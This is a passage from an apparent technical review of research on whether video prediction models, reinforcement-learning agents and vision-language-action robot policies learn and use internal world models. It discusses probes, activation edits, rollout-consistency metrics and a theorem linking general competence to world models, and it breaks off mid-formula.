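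This redundancy makes direction hard to edit. When Joseph and colleagues edited the activations along one probe's direction, the result was still more than 80° from the target on average. Editing along all the probe directions reduced the error to less than 0.5°. They got a better estimate of the error by reading the edited activations with a new probe, which was trained on separate clips and not used to construct the edits. That error was 11.9° after edits based on 20 probes, compared with 82.9° without any edit. Both tests measured the outcome with a probe, so they don't show whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions would change.

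### Possible and impossible events

Joseph and colleagues also used IntPhys, a benchmark of matched clips in which one version breaks a physical rule, for example by having an object vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its path. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers could barely tell possible clips from impossible ones, with an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the model, then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar rise, even though it learns by predicting pixels, an approach that did poorly in the behavioural tests of Garrido and colleagues. So a probe trained on labelled examples may find a distinction that doesn't show up in a model's predictions.

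A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, uses one set of position and velocity variables for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues tested whether the encoder works this way by comparing the directions in activation space that their probes used for motion and for plausibility. The directions overlapped by 7% to 13%, about as much as expected for random directions, and the researchers concluded that the encoder has separate representations for the two tasks. This is evidence against a simple shared code, but the encoder could still calculate plausibility from motion and store the result along different directions.

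The two abilities do depend on some of the same processing. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches in the Physics Emergence Zone, R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to control the plausibility judgement directly. Alam trained a linear probe on the fifth layer, counting from zero, of a small VideoMAE model, where it classified IntPhys clips with 70.1% accuracy. Alam then added the probe's direction to the model's activations on 72 test clips. Adding it at strength 5 raised the predicted probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

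The same probe was used to choose the direction and to measure the edit's effect, which makes this result almost inevitable. If the probe computes w·h + b, adding α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ to h raises its output by exactly α‖w‖, whether or not the network uses that direction. Alam also reports that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and infers that the representation is localised earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, so edits at later layers could not change its output. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are informative because they still changed the probe's verdict after passing through the layers in between, although Alam did not compare them with edits in random directions. A stronger test would check whether the edit changes the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder predicts.

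### Contact and hidden objects

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, compared their edits with random ones. They trained three kinds of small prediction network on 900 simulated sequences of two objects. A third of the sequences showed free motion, a third collisions, and a third an object that was temporarily hidden. The networks received object data, such as positions and velocities, instead of images. Given the first eight frames, the networks predicted the next eight more accurately than a rule that kept each object's velocity constant.

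A probe could tell the three kinds of event apart perfectly in all nine trained networks (three designs, each trained three times). When Liu and Chen then removed the direction associated with contact, the error in predicted positions around collisions rose by 0.00317, compared with about 0.00135 when they removed a matched random direction. Removing the contact direction also had a larger effect than removing random groups of directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels, so the networks appear to use something specific to contact when they predict a collision.

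The result for object permanence, the continued existence of a hidden object, was less clear. Removing its direction raised the error by 0.00711 while the object was hidden, a larger effect than for contact. But removing a matched random direction raised it more, by about 0.00845. The networks may well keep track of a hidden object, but Liu and Chen have not isolated where they do so.

### The weights behind memory

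DreamerV3's memory is a recurrent state that works alongside a latent state made of discrete categories (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched the network's weights for small circuits that support this memory. Sobotka used gradients, the signals that guide training, to decide which weights to keep.

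Some circuits retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. They emerged early in training, and switching off everything outside them improved agents that had not finished training. Sobotka also edited the circuits to change an agent's behaviour and succeeded in 90% of cases on average. The agent keeps working with only the circuit left, which is more direct evidence of use than a probe can give. Researchers would still need probes to identify the facts that the circuit stores.

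### Motion in a driving model

*Drive-HWM* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) probed a world model designed to run in a car. The model's slow part, built on V-JEPA, runs once every eight steps and predicts optical flow, the distance and direction that each pixel moves between frames. A faster part receives the latent codes behind these predictions and chooses the next action.

Fan and colleagues trained four versions of the slow part, each with a different prediction target. They then froze each version and trained linear probes on its codes to read the ego vehicle's future motion. The version that predicted optical flow scored 83.7, compared with 76.8 for camera images, 74.5 for depth maps and 71.2 for overhead maps of the scene. Optical flow also scored highest for "motion consistency", at 76.1 against 69.4 for camera images.

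Optical flow measures motion, so a model trained to predict it should make motion easy to read. Fan and colleagues did not probe an untrained network or V-JEPA before driving training, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from learning to predict traffic. The ranking also only partly matched driving performance, since the version that predicted camera images came second in the probe tests but drove worst of the four. How easily the car's own motion can be read from a representation is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful that representation is for planning.

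The slow part's contribution to driving is uncertain. On the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the fast part scored 93.0 on its own. With the slow part added, the score is 93.8 in the paper's tables but 93.3 in its text.

### From a rolling ball to a robot at work

These experiments suggest that learning to predict or reconstruct video often makes the position and motion of visible objects easy to read from a model. The evidence that models use this information is much weaker. The best controlled example is Liu and Chen's contact test, but their networks never had to find an object in an image.

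The scenes are also far simpler than those a robot encounters. Breakout and Pong are flat, and the camera above the rolling ball never moves. In video from a moving car, almost every pixel shifts even if the street is empty, so a network has to separate the car's motion from that of other road users. To do that, it must first encode camera motion, and Musa, Forghani and colleagues found in *What, Where, and How* that both V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 do.

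Joseph and colleagues also didn't test how models represent the effects of actions. The encoders they probed receive only video, while the world models for Atari also receive the player's moves. Meta's robot version of V-JEPA 2 keeps the video encoder frozen and adds a predictor that takes the arm's actions as input, so the findings about direction may carry over to how the robot represents what it sees. They don't cover the predictor, which has to represent how a push or a grip changes the scene. That change also depends on weight and friction, which the probes could not have tested for because every ball had the same mass and friction was set to zero.

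## Do the internal dynamics follow the real ones?

A world model first encodes its observations and then predicts what happens next, and a probe usually tests only the encoding. Suppose the encoder correctly represents a stopped van 40 metres ahead, but the dynamics model moves the car forward at 5 metres per second instead of 10. A probe on the encoder's output would give the correct distance and would not reveal the error. Four seconds into a rollout, the van is still 20 metres away in the model, although a real car that held its speed would have reached it.

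Such an error can start in the encoder. A single image shows where the van is but not how fast the car is approaching it, so an encoder can get every position right and still give the dynamics model a poor estimate of speed. The dynamics model can also introduce errors of its own, and either kind can build up over a rollout.

### When is a world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a definition that covers both stages. Let s be the true state of the surroundings, F the rule by which the real world changes it, and r(s) the latent state that the encoder computes when the world is in state s. With f as the learned dynamics model, a world model is faithful if, for every state and action,

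f(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))

and if r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′.

Under the first condition, encoding the van at 40 metres and then predicting one second of steady driving must give the same code as driving for one second and then encoding the van at 30 metres. The second condition rules out a collapsed encoder, which would meet the first condition perfectly.

Their metric for the first condition is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and makes a rollout of H steps using the recorded actions. The researchers then compare the predicted latent state, ẑ, with the one that the encoder computes from the real observations, z:

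LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − z̄_H)²

The sums run over all test episodes and over every number in the latent state that varies between episodes, and z̄ is the average across episodes. Suppose the latent state were just the distance to the van, and the true distances in three episodes were 10, 20 and 30 metres. Predictions of 12, 20 and 28 would give 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Predictions that were all 10 metres too long would give 1 − 300/200 = −0.5, which is worse than always predicting the average. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use probes to check the second condition. If a probe can recover the true state, the encoder probably maps different states to different latent states.

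### Three ways to break a world model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added faults to a perfect world model to see which tests would detect each one. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to swing a pole upright and balance it. Five numbers describe the true state: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. At each decision, a planner tried 50 random action sequences in its world model and carried out the first action of the best one. The world model was the simulator itself, and the researchers added random noise to it in one place at a time.

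| Latent state | Where the noise enters | Nonlinear probe | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | Dynamics | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| The true state, scrambled but recoverable | Dynamics | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| The true state, scrambled but recoverable | Encoder | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first case, a probe reads the state perfectly at every noise level, because the noise enters only when the model predicts. The planner still chooses worse actions as the noise grows. A more powerful probe would not detect the problem, because the encoded state contains no error.

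The second case adds a scrambling step that mixes the five numbers without losing any information. A linear probe does badly here even without noise, when the dynamics are exact, so anyone relying on its score would wrongly conclude that the dynamics are faulty.

In the third case, small encoder errors grow over a 30-step rollout, but the planner can still do well, probably because it starts each decision from a new observation. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics model is at fault or that the agent will fail.

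### High reward, poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three trained models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. LeWM (LeWorldModel) is a JEPA model that learns without reward, and a planner uses it after training. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swing a pendulum up and balance it) and Reacher (touch a target with a two-jointed arm). The researchers trained some copies of each model on camera images and others on the true state, then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

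With image inputs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was 29.6% with images and 97.4% with the true state. When the image-based rollouts were decoded with probes, the predicted pole angle diverged from the real one within 30 steps for all three models. The paper gives those 30 steps as 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one passage and 0.3 seconds in another.

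The encoders cause part of the problem. Probes read positions from the encoded current state with errors of 0% to 7% in most conditions, where 100% is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Velocity errors were 3% to 22%, and were much larger for models trained on images than for those trained on the true state. Adding the true velocities to the encoded images raised TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but did not help DreamerV3.

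Missing velocities can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the models received the complete state after the same kind of scrambling as before. LeWM solved CartPole with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, although the scrambled input still contained all the information.

The table compares LRC with reward for two of the models on CartPole.

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
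|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 lost almost no reward when its 30-step forecasts became nearly useless. LeWM forecast well from images but still failed the task, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute to the swing-up taking longer than 30 steps. LeWM learned partly from random episodes like those in the test, while TD-MPC2 learned from its own attempts at the task, so TD-MPC2's poor LRC may be partly due to unfamiliar situations in the test.

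Three toy tasks can refute the assumption that a successful agent must have an accurate world model, because that takes only one counterexample, but they can't show how common it is for an agent to succeed without one. The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithful modelling is too strong, because LeWM solved CartPole from the true state with an LRC of 99.9%. The tasks also have only a few variables and no randomness, unlike a street. If the van might pull out or stay, even a perfect model can't score 100%, because it has to allow for both futures and only one happens.

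### Does the model predict the effect of an action?

A planner compares the predicted outcomes of different actions, so it depends on the predicted difference between those outcomes. In the van example, a model that predicts a gap of 30 metres after one second, whether or not the car brakes, is wrong by at most 2 metres, but its predictions don't include any effect of braking.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested such differences directly. From the same starting state, Vakalis ran matched action sequences in a simulator and in the world model, then compared their effects on one quantity after five steps. Vakalis interpreted the model's forecast only if a probe could read the quantity from the encoded present state and detect the actions' real effect in the encoded real outcomes. Without these checks, a failure of the probe could be mistaken for a failure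 of the model's dynamics.

For three LeWM models of Cheetah, a simulated runner, the probe read forward speed. Its R² was about 0.6 for the present speed and 0.13 to 0.20 for the real effects of the actions. For the predicted effects, R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect. The probe was inaccurate even on real outcomes, but that alone would not produce values so far below zero.

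The latent state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part of the change that encoded speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A measure that averages over the whole latent state, such as LRC, could miss this error.

The failure was milder in other tests. Five PreJEPA models, which predict the features of a frozen image encoder, shrank the effects on Cheetah almost to zero instead of distorting them. On a second task, where a simulated finger spins an object, one of three LeWM models did worse than predicting no effect, and the other two captured part of the effect. For all 11 models, the probe was less accurate on the predicted outcome than on the real one.

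A common way to detect unreliable forecasts is to train several copies of a model and see where their predictions differ. Among the PreJEPA models, this disagreement tracked the error well for actions like those a trained policy would take (a rank correlation of 0.68), but not in the less familiar situations produced by random actions (0.03), where a warning would matter most.

### Does a correction last?

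If a model's internal state is wrong, someone could correct it and let the model continue. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tested how much of the correction survives. They let a world model predict four steps, changed its internal state once, and then let it run for eight more steps without help. A second run used the same actions and random noise but no edit. If q(h) is the quality of the prediction h steps after the edit, the gain is

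gain(h) = q_edited(h) − q_untouched(h)

The immediate gain is gain(0), and the sustained gain is the average of gain(1) to gain(8). The best correction available was activation patching, which replaces the model's activations with ones computed from the real observation at that moment. Yao and colleagues applied it to DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, a world model that uses a transformer as its memory, and ran each model on CartPole and two video games.

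Patching improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but in six the sustained gain was smaller than the immediate one. In one episode of the platform game CoinRun, patching raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it, so the advantage had shrunk from 24 points to 9. The corrected terrain may have scrolled out of view by then, so the smaller advantage doesn't prove that the dynamics are faulty.

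When a model is in use, the real activations aren't available to copy, so the correction has to come from a rule learned on earlier examples. Yao and colleagues tried ten such rules, and patching beat all of them in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. One rule, which inverted a probe to compute the edit that should produce the desired readout, changed the later scores by less than a quarter of a point in eight combinations. Of the 90 pairings of a rule with a combination, 25 helped on validation data but did harm on new data.

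To find which parts of the model carry a correction forward, the researchers reset one part at a time to its unedited value. In DIAMOND, most of the effect passed through the newest generated frame, and in STORM it passed through both the latent state and the memory. In DreamerV3, the researchers had edited the latent state, but the later effect depended on the recurrent memory. Training one of the rules on the four predictions after the edit, instead of on the edited prediction, increased the sustained gain in five of the nine combinations.

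### Taxi routes and planets

The same doubt arose earlier about networks without a separate dynamics model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network predicted the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

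A network's ability to make legal moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, in which any column that isn't full is a legal move. A network that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less out of 1, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-route network's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns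 reduced the share of valid routes from a shortest-route network from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the random-route network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe given an intersection and a legal turn predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time. The network also used this map. When they changed the network's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, it chose the correct final turn in 93% of test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

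They traced the illegal turns to errors in locating the taxi on the map. The codes for different intersections overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens until the signal for another intersection can override it. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the stricter test from 0.52 to 0.69.

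This answers the original criticism only in part. For the two shortest-route networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had reported much higher figures for these networks, but they averaged over positions along the rides. Beckmann and colleagues counted each intersection once, however rarely taxis pass it. Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trained the network to predict its own next latent state, which brought the reconstructed map closer to the real one. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, this added objective raised the share of correct next intersections from 81.9% to 94.8%. The choice between random and shortest routes made a much larger difference.

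In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a second challenge. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a few examples of gravitational force, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from them. It predicted the forces poorly. Formulas fitted to its predictions for five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's.

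In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute the distances that gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Their transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, when it had a long input history, and developed a representation of force when it had only the most recent positions.

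A network can learn the underlying dynamics from prediction alone if its design suits the problem. Liu and colleagues could limit their network's memory to the last two positions because they knew in advance that Newton's law requires no more. Engineers can't shorten a self-driving car's memory like this, because the car would lose track of a pedestrian who had stepped behind a van.

### Does a model need to be accurate about everything?

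One reply to these findings is that a model needs to be accurate only where its task requires it. Vakalis traces this view to research on "value equivalence" by Farahmand, Grimm and others, in which a model must correctly predict only what affects the value of the policies being considered. Faithfulness is a much stricter standard because it requires a different code for every state. A driving model that ignores the colour of the van's paint is no worse at driving, but it is unfaithful if that colour counts as part of the state.

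TD-MPC2's high reward on CartPole supports the reply, and so does a finding about the taxi network. For 91% of intersections, the network's code for the intersection is closest to the average code for intersections with the same legal turns, so mistaking one for another often does no harm. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar tendency in Othello, where networks often reconstructed the wrong board but the right set of legal moves, and they treated it as a sign of a missing world model. The taxi network, however, shows this tendency while also having an accurate map.

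It is hard to know what the task requires. Vakalis found that the accuracy of predicted rewards was an unreliable guide in five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes, all running Cheetah. Their reward predictions were similarly accurate, but models with larger errors in predicting the runner's motion tended to earn less reward (a rank correlation of −0.90). The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst motion predictions, and it earned very little reward. Five related models on one task are limited evidence, but they show that a model can look accurate on reward and still lack something the task needs. LeWM's errors on Cheetah also concerned speed, which the task rewards, although LeWM had never been trained on the reward.

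A task's requirements can also change. The shortest-route networks were good enough for ordinary rides but failed once a few turns were replaced. So the reply is convincing for a fixed task in familiar conditions, especially if the planner can correct itself at every step. Driving is not such a task, because roadworks and other drivers keep forcing a car off its preferred path.

A more useful standard for a car would lie between reward and full faithfulness. Engineers could list the quantities that matter, such as the gap to the van, and check whether the model predicts how braking or swerving changes them, including in rare situations. Vakalis's protocol takes this form and fixes the quantity, time horizon and conditions before the test. So far, it has produced forecast results only for the simulated runner and finger.

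## Do robots trained only to act still learn a world model?

Engineers usually train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to reproduce the motor commands in recorded demonstrations. Training penalizes only errors in those commands, not failures to predict what happens next. Researchers call a policy "model-free" if it has no explicit world model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites an argument that a VLA learns about language and objects from captioned images, but that robot actions are its only training signal about physics. It is not obvious that this signal is enough to produce an implicit world model.

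### Competence at many goals implies a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a model as an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent sees the full state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as shattering a cup. Finally, it assumes that the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.

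A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a cup and then lifting it, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

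Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds with a probability of 0.8. Researchers who don't know this number can extract it from the robot's choices, without access to its activations:

1. They pick a number of attempts, such as 10, and a threshold, k.
2. They offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then grip the cup 10 times with at most k successes, or press a blue button and then grip it 10 times with more than k successes.
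3. They record which button it presses. The robot doesn't need to make the attempts.
4. They raise k from 1 until the robot switches to red, and estimate the probability as (k − ½)/10.

At k = 7, blue is the best choice because the probability of more than seven successes is 68%. At k = 8, red is the best choice because the probability of at most eight successes is 62%. The estimate is therefore 7.5/10 = 0.75.

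A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, but the error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so 10 attempts give a depth of 21. With δ = 0.1, the error for the grip is at most 0.13 at that depth, 0.04 at depth 201 and 0.013 at depth 2,001. At depth 2,001, the probability could be recovered to within 0.04 even from a robot that succeeds a tenth as often as the best agent. The bound is less useful for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the error at depth 201 can be as large as the probability, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

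Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At the greatest goal depth, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure but doesn't show that model-free training produces a model.

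### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals must all be met by its next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If a robot prefers to grip the cup from the left, its success rates might be 90% for the left and 80% for the right, or 9% and 8%. Its choice shows which grip is more likely to work but not the probability for either. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Deeper goals give more information because researchers can compare a count of successes with a threshold they choose.

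### Brooks's robots

The theorem bears on an older dispute about whether robots need internal representations. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed building robots from parallel activities that each connect perception directly to action, instead of from modules that exchange representations. Mobile robots of this kind operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Richens and colleagues summarise the idea as the world being its own best model, since a robot that can look again has less need to predict.

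In the passages quoted in a historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argues specifically against an objective model that identifies every object and tracks it over time. According to the study, he later remarked that critics often took his paper to advocate no representation at all.

The theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request, so Brooks's robots, which had a limited set of built-in activities, don't contradict it. Nor does TD-MPC2, which had only one task when it earned high rewards on CartPole despite inaccurate rollouts. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a world model, but a warehouse robot that repeats one movement all day could still do without one.

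### What the theorem leaves open

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons, and its choices would reveal nothing. The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state, such as any robot with cameras. But it requires that success depend on the real state, including parts the agent can't observe. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

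Cifuentes also simplified the goals so that each one offers a choice between just two sequences. The error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. But household robots aren't given goals like gripping a cup ten times and failing at least twice, so it is hard to say whether a real VLA is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. Even a table listing the right first action for every goal would contain a model in their sense, because researchers could extract the probabilities from it. To find out whether a network computes predictions and acts on them, researchers have to examine its activations.

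### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so Sokoban falls outside the theorem's assumptions. The agent, called DRC, has three recurrent layers that each update three times before every move, and it was trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Researchers already knew that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

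For each square of the grid, the researchers probed for two concepts, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". Linear probes that read only a square's 32 activations in a layer predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, routes grew forward from a box or backward from a target, and a longer route replaced one that would not work. The researchers also made the agent wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 games. Over the 15 extra updates this allowed, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well, as we would expect if it was refining a plan.

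To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to the first square of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route, compared with when random vectors of similar size were added.

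| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the probe directions did better in every case. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes decode.

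The Sokoban results are weaker evidence for a full world model. The probes read what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result, but they don't show that the agent could predict the outcome of any other action. The evidence that the agent evaluates and rejects plans comes mostly from individual examples. Sokoban also has no randomness or hidden information, and DRC's layers have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other network design, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general. Other researchers have since used the method to study a driving network.

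### Does OpenVLA predict the next scene?

OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter VLA trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenVLA's activations predict how the scene will change. The test used 100 episodes from each of the four sections of LIBERO, a benchmark of tasks for a robot arm, for a total of 66,931 steps.

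The network first turns each camera image into embeddings, the codes that its main layers receive. The researchers averaged these over all image patches to get one list of numbers, e, for each step. Consecutive scenes are almost identical, so predicting the next embedding would be trivial. The probes had to predict the change instead:

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

They did this for 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps ahead, using activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The table gives the R² of the best probe on test data.

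| LIBERO section | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the current embeddings alone. The best probes that used activations scored higher in all 16 cases, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

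### A prediction or an intention?

OpenVLA's activations must contain information about its next movement, because its task is to output that movement. In repetitive demonstrations, the movement may be enough to predict the next scene. If the arm always carries a mug to the same plate, a probe can learn that an intended movement to the left goes with a certain change in the image. The probe would then have learned the dynamics itself, from a network that had only chosen an action. A probe that received the current embeddings and the chosen action would be a fairer baseline.

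The scores rise with distance into the future, whereas errors in a rollout normally build up. The probes may be picking up the general course of a familiar task. Noise could also explain the rise, since according to Molinari and colleagues it dominates the change over a single step.

The baseline had other disadvantages too. In 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe received the embeddings as well as the activations, so it had more information than the baseline. Averaging over patches also removes much of the scene's layout from the embeddings. OpenVLA's layers process the patches separately and could compute the gripper's distance from the mug before the researchers average the activations. The activations may therefore predict the change better because they describe the present scene better.

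In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, probes sometimes did better on the embeddings than on the activations, so further training seems to have added something that the probes can read. But in copies fine-tuned on LIBERO, the activations had a smaller advantage over the embeddings than in the original model. This fits poorly with the idea that the probes read only the intended movement, since fine-tuning should have taught the network these movements. It also fits poorly with the idea that OpenVLA needs the prediction to do the tasks well.

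Molinari and colleagues also argue mathematically that future states should be recoverable from an optimal robot's activations. The argument relies on there being enough independent features to approximate any such prediction, and it would work equally well with features that no robot had learned. It also assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover what would happen if the robot acted differently.

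The researchers say they ran no interventions because of the averaging. Even if OpenVLA's activations contain a prediction, nothing yet shows that the model uses it to choose an action, whereas the edits did show this for the Sokoban agent. A first step would be to adapt Vakalis's test to check whether the activations predict the different outcomes of two movements from the same scene.

### Adding prediction to a VLA

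*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a related test, which its authors have not yet run. They plan to train a world model on the embeddings from a VLA's frozen image encoder and measure how its errors grow over a rollout. They suggest success would mean that VLAs carry an implicit, usable model of the world's dynamics. But the added world model would learn the dynamics itself, so success would mainly show that the embeddings contain enough information to learn them from.

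Other developers don't rely on action training to produce predictive knowledge. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a method called implicit future alignment, which adds a second training error:

L = 1 − cos(MLP(x), z)

Here x is a middle layer's activations for the image, z is a code of the coming scenes, and MLP is a small network that predicts z from x. The error is zero when the prediction points in the same direction as z. Developers discard the small network after training, as they do with Latent-WAM's dynamics model, and the robot runs the same policy network as before.

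## What do the internal features of robot policies stand for?

Molinari and colleagues probed OpenVLA for something they had chosen in advance, the change in the scene. Other researchers look inside VLAs without choosing a target first, searching for units or features that respond to something recognisable, such as a grasp. They then change those units or features while the robot works and watch what the arm does.

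### Units that match words

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations. In many VLAs, including OpenVLA, they reassign a few rarely used tokens to movements, so the network outputs an action the same way it once output a word. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined how much of the original language survives this training.

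They looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

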